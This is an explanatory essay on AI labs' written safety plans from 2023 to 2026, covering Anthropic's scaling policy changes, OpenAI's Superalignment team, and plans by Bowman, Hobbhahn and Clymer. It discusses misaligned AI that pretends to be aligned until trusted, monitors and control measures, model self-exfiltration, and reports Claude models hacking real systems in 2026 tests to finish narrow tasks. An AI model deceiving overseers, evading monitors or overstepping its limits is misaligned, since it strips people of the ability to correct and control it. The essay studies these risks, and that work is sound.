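The argument also assumes that a dangerous AI will make visible mistakes. The commenter thought it would, because systems that get multiplication wrong are unlikely to deceive people flawlessly. Karnofsky answered that people are unreliable too, yet some of them manage to work undercover or carry out coups. He developed this point in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). There might be no small disaster to learn from, because a misaligned AI's best strategy, he said, might be to do nothing wrong until people had put it in charge of everything.

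A third commenter objected to the careful lab. He argued that such a lab has to attract investors and staff, so it will oppose any rule that would really slow it down, and that its products will push rivals to hurry. He guessed, without much method, that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had brought advanced AI three to five months closer. Karnofsky replied that releasing a product early is very different from making transformative AI arrive sooner, but admitted that he had worried about the same effect in mid-2022. He became less concerned after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because the race was then under way and one more competitor made less difference.

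### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic planned for different scenarios based on how hard safety would turn out to be, and gave itself a different job in each. In the optimistic scenarios, safety is largely achievable with existing methods, such as training on human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback guided by written principles. Anthropic would then speed up beneficial uses of AI and might work on problems such as job losses and shifts of power between countries.

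Anthropic expected safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios. In the easier ones, researchers could make steady progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI. In the harder ones, it considered mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations, the most promising approach. In the pessimistic scenarios, Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence that safety methods cannot prevent a catastrophe and to sound the alarm. If the situation were only nearly hopeless, Anthropic might instead push for safety research and a halt to AI progress in the meantime.

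Much of the research serves all three cases. Anthropic wanted better ways to make AI safe and to measure how safe it is. Even if the safety methods failed, good measurements would help convince everyone else of the danger.

The measurements are the difficult part. Anthropic expected successful training methods to produce models that appeared aligned even in very hard tests, either because the problem was easy or because the models were pretending to be aligned. It thought telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible with other approaches, but "merely very difficult" with interpretability, which it called a big, risky bet. The portfolio is therefore less diversified than it looks, because in the most dangerous cases Anthropic needs interpretability to succeed before it can know which job to do.

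Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three cases and did not say what findings would move it from one to another. It said that everyone should act as if the pessimistic case might be true until there was enough evidence against it. Yet it was building systems that should not be built if that case is true. It defended this by arguing that some dangers appear only in large models, and that vital research would slow down if a cautious lab fell far behind. It also promised to publish commitments not to develop models beyond a certain level of ability unless it could meet safety standards.

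### The DeepMind team's slides

Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who posts as Vika, shared slides on the alignment team's strategy in the same week. The team started from the path to catastrophe it considered most likely. In that scenario, a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers meant, or learns a goal that matches theirs only in training. It then secretly seeks power, and the people in charge don't understand the warnings in time.

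The team wanted to catch this early. It pictured training as a path through the space of possible models that ends, by default, at a dangerous one. Researchers would look for key points on the path, such as a moment when training rewarded deception, and intervene there to steer training towards a safe model. Some projects aimed to build aligned models directly, for example by helping people supervise work they couldn't easily judge. Others aimed to detect problems by examining a model's internal reasoning or testing for dangerous abilities. The team was less confident than OpenAI that the direct methods would work by default, so it relied more on detection. It also put less emphasis on automated alignment research.

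The slides listed the hopes that all this depended on. One was that the methods would never have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, because they would take effect before training produced one. This helps explain how the team could expect to learn from experiments and still mostly agree with MIRI about the first critical try. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, one member had added that getting that try right might depend heavily on holding back a system's abilities until its alignment was ready. The slides did not explain how DeepMind would do this.

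Another hope was that developers have the advantage during training, since they choose the data, can inspect the model and can start again. One commenter objected that the model needs to win only once. A member of the team replied that this made only some difference, because people also need to succeed only once in building an aligned system that ends the period of danger. A reader thought the plan was good overall but vague in places. He wrote that "Mitigating goal misgeneralization" sounded more like the name of a problem than a piece of research.

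### How far this answered MIRI

The two statements suggest that Yudkowsky's impression that neither lab had a plan was too strong. Soares's guess that people inside the labs had pieces of plans was closer, at least for DeepMind. DeepMind's slides gave the alignment team's views, without the company's official endorsement, and the team said they weren't meant as a complete plan. The team changed the post's title because some readers had taken the slides for everything it had thought about the subject. Anthropic's statement represented the whole company's views. It is unclear whether MIRI's challenge prompted either statement. Anthropic said it was writing because more people had become aware of AI progress.

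Bensinger had asked labs to list their crucial assumptions in one place and to include branches where they expected to learn something. DeepMind's team nearly met the first request, and Anthropic described branches but not what would lead it to follow each one. Bensinger had also ruled out relying on a lab to be conscientious once it had AGI. A promise to sound the alarm amounts to nearly the same thing if it doesn't specify what evidence would trigger the alarm or who would decide. Neither lab explained how the world would deal with other developers after one lab had built a safe system. Karnofsky, who did not run a lab, did discuss that problem.

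### Karnofsky since 2023

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and still defends the main argument. He told 80,000 Hours that July that humanity was handling AI about as badly as it could, but that the odds of a good outcome were roughly even. His 2023 figure of "more than 10 per cent" was a minimum and applied only to avoiding a takeover, so the two estimates don't show that he had become more optimistic. He did say that the technical news had given him more hope. For over two years, AI had been capable enough to study but too weak to take over, and developers had got further than he expected by training it on short, well-defined tasks, which give it less reason to seek power.

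That breathing space may be running out. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer. He concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that precautions could keep up. He asked for a slower pace rather than the halt that Anthropic had discussed in 2023 for a nearly pessimistic scenario.

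Karnofsky has changed his mind more about individual measures. He once expected little from alignment research, but by 2025 he wanted to "shovel people into it" because researchers could finally test their ideas on capable models. He had also come to think that some promises to prevent model theft made little sense, and he put more weight on stopping people from planting hidden loyalties in models.

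Karnofsky said in 2025 that labs' voluntary standards should not have included promises to pause alone while competitors went ahead. He then led the work on a new version of Anthropic's safety framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he acknowledged that the new version's move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. One commenter on that piece disputed the suggestion that his views had been consistent, pointing out that he had once written a report in favour of "if-then commitments". The playbook partly supports Karnofsky, since he said in it that labs could abandon a voluntary standard with few consequences. But he had hoped that governments would by then be making the standards firmer.

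In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a forum post from late November, CA23 (2026) inferred from Anthropic's behaviour that the company means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. This is nearly the large success Karnofsky described. But he imagined a lead of several months, and CA23 expects less than one month, which is a practical problem for his case for a careful lab.

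Karnofsky also told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to get the risk down to a low level unless government policy played an important part, with the same rules for everyone. Separate measures may still improve the odds without that. But he considered such policy necessary for low risk, and necessary steps were his own reason for saying that people need a plan.

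## 2023–2024: Plans that were written down and what became of them

In July 2023, a month after Karnofsky published his playbook, OpenAI announced a plan with a deadline and a budget. In September 2024, a researcher at Anthropic listed what his company would need to do before superhuman AI arrived. By then, many people in the safety field were following an informal plan. One of them wrote it down in April 2026, after parts of it had failed. All three plans rely on AI systems to do much of the alignment research.

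### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. It put Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in charge of a new team and promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to extend the last step of OpenAI's 2022 approach by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and running it on a vast scale.

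The team first needed one such researcher that it could trust. It would look for a training method that works on tasks people can't judge for themselves, again using AI systems to help judge the results. It would then search the trained model automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, it would misalign some models on purpose and see whether its methods caught them. If its tests missed a fault it had planted, the team would have no reason to trust them on a model whose aims nobody knew.

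OpenAI said it assumed that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, that aligning it was fundamentally a machine learning problem, and that researchers could study much of the problem on existing models. In a footnote, it warned that models might one day detect and undermine their supervision during training. It also set its team the demanding standard of convincing other researchers that the team had succeeded. But OpenAI didn't promise to hold back a superintelligence that nobody knew how to align. It only hoped that the findings would help people "plan appropriately" if confidence in the solutions fell short.

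The team lasted ten months. Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until they reached a "breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Sutskever, in a much milder farewell, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

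The team never received the promised computing power, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). It got far less in the regular quarterly budgets, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

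Nobody had told the team exactly what the 20 per cent meant. Even if OpenAI had delivered in full, the team might have received much less than a fifth of the company's computing power. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and its supply doubled every year after that, which makes 1,500 units over four years. The team would get 1.3 per cent of that if the promise meant 20 units in total, or about 5 per cent if it meant 20 units every year. OpenAI could also have kept its promise by providing almost nothing until the fourth year.

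Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. If they are right, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning, which would mean OpenAI's leaders had never really backed the plan.

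Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, went further than the evidence when it concluded that OpenAI was apparently no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by calling for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", with more weight on models under development than on theories about future ones. Many defenders of iteration hold that view and take the risk seriously. But the view doesn't explain why OpenAI left its promise unfulfilled without saying so, and the company did not respond to Kahn's questions. Nobody found out whether the plan would have worked.

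### A checklist for Anthropic

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, set out his best guess at what the company needed to do. He published it with the company's permission but not on its behalf, and he thought most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

Bowman divided the work into three chapters. In the first, a lab prepares for AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely. In the second, which he called "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", that AI exists and speeds up research, but people can still loosely follow what it is doing. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman and acts too fast for anyone to keep up.

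The first chapter has 19 goals. Staying close to the most advanced AI was perhaps the top priority, because Bowman thought a lab without the best models would lose most of its chance to contribute to safety. The lab would also need to align its early systems well enough to get useful research from them, and build safeguards that would hold even if those systems tried to do serious harm. Other goals concerned security, better tests and preparing for a possible pause. The second chapter has six goals. One is to have "fully, perfectly solved" either alignment or a related problem, such as making an AI that reliably accepts correction, by the end of the chapter. The third chapter has no goals. Bowman hoped the important decisions would be over by then, and that any left would go to institutions with democratic legitimacy.

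He wasn't certain of any of his assumptions, and he took the goals more seriously than the division into chapters. He was least sure about the second chapter. It would probably begin gradually but might end abruptly if AI started to improve AI very quickly, so a lab would have to be ready for the third chapter sooner than seemed natural. He also thought alignment research in the second chapter might look quite different from the work of 2024. The plan is therefore most detailed for the period when mistakes would do the least harm.

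One commenter asked for a clear exit plan that would describe when the lab could stop worrying and argue that this situation was acceptable. He doubted that anyone would solve alignment perfectly, since Bowman had named no concrete research that might achieve it. He preferred to stop at AIs about as able as top human experts, make them trustworthy enough to take over the remaining work, and then delay anything much more capable for several years. He also pointed out that governments might use whatever plans people had already written. If he is right, officials in a hurry may simply do what the labs expect, so leaving the last chapter blank does not keep the decision open for wiser people.

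By late 2026 the first chapter's results were mixed. Anthropic had stayed close to the frontier, but it was much less sure about alignment. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described the ideal as understanding alignment well enough that a lab could trust an apparent success, but said researchers were unlikely to get there in time. Bowman had also thought the world urgently needed trusted outside organisations to rule on whether a lab's safety arguments were good enough. Outside evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic with access like an employee's, but seeing a lab's evidence does not by itself give them the final say.

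Even the start of the second chapter has been as unclear as Bowman expected. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's main threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted in its record of policy updates (2026) that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

### The promise to pause

One of Bowman's goals was a good responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's name for its safety framework. He proposed judging the policy by what he called the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing fears about AGI. If the policy is well written, another lab that adopts it should behave safely even with someone in charge who thinks those fears are nonsense, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see.

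The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, stated that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety measures fell behind its models (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The changelog in the 2026 version and the company's record of updates show how Anthropic loosened this and other requirements.

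| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months. An early ability to copy itself and survive unaided now leads to more testing of a model, without automatically requiring stricter safeguards. |
| March 2025 | Dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. |
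| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its current security standard must stop. |
| February 2026 | Limited the commitment to delay to certain situations involving competitors. |
| April 2026 | Stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. |

Anthropic also tightened some parts of its plan. In 2024 it added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research, and it kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 change looks worse because Anthropic put the security standard into effect that same month. Anthropic argued that the dangers concerned did not depend much on insiders stealing a model.

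Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite mattered most. Anthropic will now delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all of them can show their own models are safe. It has not promised to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, although this is the case that worries people most. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead would be shorter than a month, the first condition may never apply.

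Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Governments had moved slowly, and RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

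Anthropic also argued that if one careful lab paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. That may be true, but people could have made the same argument in 2023, and Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The trouble with the thresholds is a stronger reason because Anthropic found it in practice, and a promise to pause when a model becomes dangerous means little if nobody can tell when that has happened.

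Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded labs' safety commitments were worthless. This case differs from OpenAI's missing chips because Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and announced the changes openly, but people who had counted on the pause could no longer do so.

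The new version would probably fail the first half of the LeCun Test, since a sceptic in charge could decide that a rival was close behind and carry on. It does better on the second half, because Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside experts review it in public. The company also replaced some firm commitments with public goals that it grades itself on. It reached one of these almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), but that goal, an automated way of finding holes in its safeguards against biological weapons, did not require it to give up anything to a competitor.

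On 30 November 2026 Anthropic did slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and security, and might extend the delay in January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to the model's release, which would be a smaller concession. Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. Bowman had worried that a pause might, at worst, ruin the company financially, but Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. Six weeks is a mild test of that fear, because Bowman had in mind a pause in which the lab would not know when it could start again.

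### The informal plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?* (2026) is a series of three quickly written posts about the three-step plan its author and many colleagues were following two years earlier. The first step was to buy time, mainly by getting labs to promise to pause if their models became dangerous. The second was to build AI that could double or triple the productivity of safety researchers, and to align or control it with whatever methods worked at that level. The third was to turn this extra work into technical and political solutions for superintelligence. This last step got the least attention, and many people hoped they could "wing it".

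People following the plan assumed that nobody could stop AI development in the near future, but there might be enough political will for conditional promises. They also assumed that they lacked the time and ability to solve alignment without AI's help, but could describe the problems clearly enough for AI to work on them. The author thinks the community largely did what it set out to do. It put people and money into Anthropic, tests for dangerous abilities, and methods for aligning and controlling existing models.

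One person reconstructed this plan already knowing how things had turned out, so it may look tidier than it did in 2024. One commenter objected that the plan belonged to the circle around Constellation, a shared office for safety researchers in Berkeley, not to the whole field. The commenter's own colleagues had spent much of their effort keeping other plans possible.

The author reports that the first step largely failed. The author belonged to the group that first proposed responsible scaling policies, and had pictured labs halting whenever tests revealed dangerous abilities. By 2026 that seemed unlikely to work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted substantially less strict policies than Anthropic, many companies' policies didn't mention withdrawing a model, and xAI had plausibly already violated its own. Even Anthropic had loosened its policy. AI was advancing so fast that nobody could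 rule out almost fully automated coding by 2028, and the Trump administration openly opposed work on AI safety. The more ambitious research, including attempts to reverse-engineer models, had not produced major results.

The second step had gone better. Improvised alignment and control methods had kept working on more capable models than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly, their written reasoning was still fairly honest, and nobody had seen one deliberately sabotage a lab. Anthropic had also caught up with OpenAI despite less computing power, which made it more believable that a careful lab could gain a lead and use it to work on safety.

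These are the author's main new reasons for answering no to the title question. Some older reasons still held: almost nobody wants to die because of misaligned AI, the American public distrusts the technology, and most government institutes and company teams working on safety had survived. The author also thought that real dangers were easier to discuss than hypothetical ones, and that European governments had become more willing to defy the United States if it pursued AI recklessly. But the author counts the community as having lost only if doom is both likely and effectively beyond its control, so someone could answer no and still think the odds are poor.

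One commenter doubted that the lack of scheming was good news, because people who expect a catastrophe also expect models to behave well until they are more capable. That summer, Claude models broke into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed these, and a separate incident in British government testing, partly to alignment faults. The models had reasoned their way to bad conclusions and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking, and none of this amounts to a long-term plot against a lab, but the improvised methods had not reliably produced a model that stays within its limits.

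### Should labs call this a last resort?

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk on his own website, objects to a step that all these plans share, having AI solve alignment. He argues that a lab that intends to do this is admitting that it can't solve the problem itself. He adds that the lab doesn't know how hard the problem is, that nobody has used the method before, and that failure could kill everyone. He compares such a lab to a space agency that wants to reach the Moon before anyone has invented metalworking, and is encouraged because it now builds its rockets from oak instead of maple.

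Dickens sees one possible defence, that a more reckless company would otherwise build superintelligence with even worse methods. He thinks this is mistaken, but he could respect a lab that said it openly. Such a lab would begin every safety plan by saying that the plan was frighteningly risky and that it was following it only because the world had not agreed to slow down. It would also say that it supported a global halt. He argues that when labs leave this out, everyone else takes the danger less seriously, which makes agreement harder and leaves careful labs feeling forced to continue.

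OpenAI made part of Dickens's disclaimer in 2023, when it wrote that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence and might not find one. Anthropic's current position is further from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for laws to slow the most advanced AI, but he also called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. If he believes that, he could not honestly sign the disclaimer. He and Dickens disagree mainly about the size of the risk, and more candour from labs would not settle that.

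Dickens argues from rules of thumb about problems of unknown difficulty, which can't show that this particular method will fail. Leike and Christiano have a specific reason for hope, that checking research is easier than doing it. But the rules of thumb do support asking a lab what would make it give up. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". He may mean it, but Anthropic tried in its first scaling policy to replace that kind of assurance with something more definite.

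### Planning or promises

Events arguably overtook all three plans within about two years, but most of the damage was to steps where a company had agreed to take on a burden later and nobody outside could enforce the agreement. When the time came, the company provided less or asked for easier terms. Anthropic did develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons because its policy required them, and it says the cost was reasonable. So a plan can probably rely on voluntary promises for moderate expenses, but it needs a law or an agreement among rivals for any step that requires a lab to stop while others continue.

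The record is much weaker evidence about whether AI can be used to align AI. OpenAI closed the team working on this before the idea had been properly tested, and the informal plan included little detail about its final step.

Writing plans down helped people see what had gone wrong. Journalists could show that OpenAI had fallen short because it had named a specific figure, and anyone can compare the versions of Anthropic's policy. It would be hard to show that a lab had broken a general promise to be careful.

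The informal plan also raises a problem for people who favour distributed effort. Nobody assigned researchers to Anthropic, but *Have we already lost?* estimates, without giving a method, that by 2026 the company employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. It concludes that the community had no real existence outside Anthropic. A commenter called this conclusion an exaggeration and pointed out that there are many other safety organisations. If the estimate is even roughly right, people who chose their own projects ended up making much the same bet, and a mistake by one company could now undo a large share of their work.

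## 2025: A demand for short-timeline plans, and a Google DeepMind researcher's reply

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn asked what a lab should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He wrote that models were becoming so capable that it was irresponsible to act without a clear plan, and he thought Sam Bowman's checklist fell well short of what was needed, given the stakes. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind liked most of Hobbhahn's suggestions, but later told another critic that it made no sense to "have a plan" in the way the safety community used the phrase.

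### A plan for AI that arrives in 2027

Hobbhahn's best guess was that an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading lab by 2027, and that a year later companies would be running between ten thousand and a million such AIs. He thought that even people who expected slower progress should give this scenario more than a 10 per cent chance, and that this was reason enough to have a plan.

MIRI had wanted plans because the first serious failure might be fatal. Hobbhahn added that some security measures can take years to build, and a lab will need them at about the time it automates its own research. They may not seem necessary until then, so they will be ready only if somebody plans ahead. People can accept this argument even if they agree with Christiano that labs will learn a lot from weaker systems.

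To keep the exercise practical, Hobbhahn imagined a lab that would follow his plan as long as it caused no more than three months' delay. He assumed that researchers would make no big breakthroughs, governments would agree to no major treaties, and nobody would stop racing. At a minimum, the lab would have to keep its models from being stolen or copying themselves out of its systems, and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up research wasn't "scheming", or secretly working against its developers. That AI might do a century of safety research in under a year, and the lab would use the results to make the next system safe. Like OpenAI and Bowman, Hobbhahn leaves the hardest research to AI, so his plan focuses on how to get an AI that a lab can trust to do it.

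He sorted the measures into two layers and considered everything in the first essential. Labs should keep models reasoning in words that people can read, and make sure those words reflect why a model acts as it does. He would accept this doubling the cost of ordinary use, and raising it up to fivefold where the stakes are high. Labs should also monitor models' reasoning and actions, and have safeguards that work even if a model is hostile and nobody can read its reasoning. The rest of the layer is better testing, strong security and a much better understanding of when models scheme.

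The second layer holds measures that Hobbhahn thought important but less urgent, including better alignment training, more openness about safety plans and a culture that puts safety first. It also includes fundamental research such as interpretability, because betting on working out the fundamentals first seemed too risky when time was short. Anthropic bet heavily on interpretability in 2023, when it did not assume that it had only two or three years. Hobbhahn doubted that any lab could build the safety culture he wanted in time, since he thought only militaries had anything like it. If a lab could manage just one part of it, he thought its leaders should agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then go looking for it.

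Hobbhahn acknowledged that his plan offered little, comparing it to asking whether a car could at least have brakes before anyone had considered seatbelts or airbags. He had not estimated how much risk each measure would remove. He also noted that a lab unwilling to wait more than three months might not accept the tradeoffs of readable reasoning either.

Hobbhahn was unsure whether safeguards used together would fail independently. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of a model's harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of the actions get past both. If they miss the same actions, 10 per cent still get through. He wanted experiments to find out which case was closer to the truth. He also suggested a prize for the best plan, and a forum post announced a contest for better safety plans that July.

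One commenter praised the post but noted that it left out governments. By assuming that they would not react in time, Hobbhahn had excluded most of the work that might make them react. The commenter sketched an alternative plan to demonstrate dangerous abilities to officials, choose and train the best people to brief them, and have proposals ready in case politicians suddenly became worried. The plan would also cover what the other labs should do if one pulled far ahead, such as merging with it or jointly pressing governments to act. The commenter thought the American government's response was hard to predict, because events such as the September 11 attacks had changed its priorities very quickly before.

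Hobbhahn agreed that somebody should write that plan. *AI 2040: Plan A* eventually provided one. In it, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion. Hobbhahn's own assumption was reasonable for a lab that has to act whatever governments do, but it is much less suitable for the safety field as a whole, which can try to influence governments.

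### Essential, or merely useful?

Shah wrote that the plan was fairly close to what he would have proposed, but he objected to its tone, which he said showed "an unwarranted amount of doom mentality". Hobbhahn had written that any plan without the whole first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. Shah thought that a lab that kept its model's reasoning honest and readable and monitored it well, but skipped the backup safeguards, would very likely keep its first research AI from scheming. He could also imagine a good outcome with weaker security than Hobbhahn wanted, even if only by luck.

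To illustrate why the wording matters, suppose the first layer has six measures and a lab has an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right. If all six are necessary and the chances are independent, the lab has only about a 26 per cent chance of success. Shah similarly said that anyone that pessimistic about leaving out one measure should expect the full plan to fail too. If each measure only lowers the risk, a lab that gets four or five right may still do well.

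Hobbhahn conceded the point. He had meant that leaving out a measure would raise the risk above the level he thought humanity should accept, which was far below certain catastrophe. With this correction, his first layer looks much more like Karnofsky's playbook than a plan. But Hobbhahn also gave an order of priority and a deadline, and Shah's objection doesn't affect either.

### An imagined lab called Magma

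Josh Clymer, whom Hobbhahn had thanked for comments, published his own plan for extreme AI risks on 29 January 2025. He wrote it for an invented lab called Magma, whose only aim is to reduce the risk that AI, or a group of people using it, takes over the world. Clymer assumed that Magma would have AI better than top human experts in less than three years.

Clymer described three ways Magma's work might end. Magma could build AI researchers at least as capable and trustworthy as its human ones and leave the rest to them. It could join its competitors in a long pause, which he preferred if they could arrange it. If it could do neither and its rivals kept going, Magma could slow down alone and let them overtake it, an outcome he called "self-destruction". This might still help, because Magma could spend more on safety and would put less pressure on the companies ahead of it. Its warnings would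 also be more believable because it had given up its position to make them.

Clymer thought Magma should develop its models at nearly full speed until AI made AI research about three times faster, accepting a slowdown of no more than about 5 per cent for safety. He thought the models would not be very dangerous before then. Magma would put most of its safety budget in this period into preparation, which meant warning people about the risks, working on security and getting ready to use AI for safety research. If AI made researchers ten times as productive for eight months, they would do more than six years' work. Clymer expected labs to waste much of this opportunity, because very few people had thought hard about how to check research done by AI.

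Clymer found it much harder to give rules for the period after that. The main question was whether Magma was still among the leaders. If it was, staying in the race might be worth a lot, but if it had fallen behind, it should probably spend heavily on safety while anyone still listened to it. One commenter thought the plan should say more about how to make AI advisers wise as well as capable, since Clymer had said that AI researchers must be at least as wise as the people they replace. Clymer replied that the handover would probably be gradual, with an AI working first like an intern and only much later like a head of research.

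Clymer explained what a lab should do when its main approach fails better than most earlier planners did. But at the start he asked Magma to do little more than any ambitious company would do anyway. The sacrifices would come later, and the labs' record from 2023 to 2026 suggests that companies tend to renegotiate such sacrifices. Clymer said his plan was not meant to be enforceable. Magma would presumably follow it, since it cares only about reducing the risk, but a real lab also has investors and customers.

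Clymer also answered the objection that nobody can predict enough to plan. He agreed that planning was difficult but thought it might be necessary anyway, because extreme risks can be hard to see coming and much of the work has to begin years ahead. His clearest example was security. Experts had told him that protecting models against the most capable governments would require a lab to work closely with its own government, which it can't arrange at the last minute.

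### What Google DeepMind published

That April, Google DeepMind published a much fuller account of its approach than its alignment team had given in its 2023 slides. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) discuss how to prevent harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. They call the approach exploratory and expect it to change. They also state the beliefs it depends on, as MIRI had asked labs to do in 2022.

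| What the company assumes | What follows for its safety work |
|---|---|
| Nothing fundamental will stop AI at human ability | People can't supervise such systems unaided, so other AI systems have to help |
| Powerful AI may arrive by 2030 | Safeguards should fit current training methods, so that developers can add them quickly |
| AI may speed up its own development | People will have little time to react, so AI may have to do more of the safety work |
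| Abilities will grow fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort grow | Developers can test the approach as they go, and can leave much more powerful systems for later |

Shah and colleagues address misuse, in which a person uses the AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. They leave out harm that an AI causes by mistake, which they think ordinary safety engineering can mostly handle. They also leave out harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, because a single developer can do little about them.

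To prevent misuse, the company first tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If it could, the company trains the model to refuse, restricts and monitors access to it, and protects it from theft. A separate team then tries to get past these protections. Because a real attacker might try much harder, the team gets advantages the attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences. The aim is a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe.

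Google DeepMind's first line of defence against misalignment is training in which AI systems help people judge a model's work, much as OpenAI proposed in 2022. In case this fails, the company also treats the model like an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

The approach covers AI that performs at least as well as 99 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. Shah and colleagues take more capable systems seriously but leave "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work. They argue that their methods needn't withstand an AI of unlimited ability, since developers can plan for the next several steps and deal with later ones when they are closer.

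That argument assumes that AI progresses smoothly as effort and computing power increase, but not necessarily over time. Suppose a company always prepares for the next three generations of models and a new one arrives every year. It has three years' warning of any problem it foresees. If AI then makes development ten times faster, the same three generations arrive in under four months. Each step may be no larger than before, but passing a law or building a new security system still takes about as long. Shah and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest that AI may have to take on more of the safety work. In his interview with Wiblin, Shah said he expected technical safety research to speed up along with everything else. He was less confident about governance, because it needs different skills and people may not want to hand it to AI.

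Speaking for himself rather than for Google DeepMind, Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team usually looked between three months and five years ahead. He expected to be able to monitor models' written reasoning for about four more years, and the team was already working on a replacement. If the team found itself unprepared, the company might slow down, pause or talk to governments. He said it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have identified every problem that superintelligence might raise, let alone to have solved them all.

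He gave 80,000 Hours an example of how quickly good advice can go out of date. Two or three years earlier, people had wanted to train models on extra writing about alignment to make them better at alignment research. By 2025 many wanted to remove such writing, because it might teach models to act like the dangerous AIs it describes and show them which safeguards to evade. A company that had promised to add the material would have had to break its promise or act against its judgement. This is a good reason not to make promises about particular techniques, but a weaker reason not to write a plan, because a lab that had written down why it was adding the material could have seen at once that the reason no longer held.

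### The argument over roadmaps

Shah and a critic argued about this on LessWrong, a forum that many safety researchers use, after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Shah had complained that people kept describing every lab's plan as having AI do its "alignment homework", which he thought was wrong at least about Google DeepMind. He saw AI systems that do research as much like new employees. Both can do more of the work, and both may be disruptive or produce work that only looks good, but nobody would describe his plan as hiring people and having them do it.

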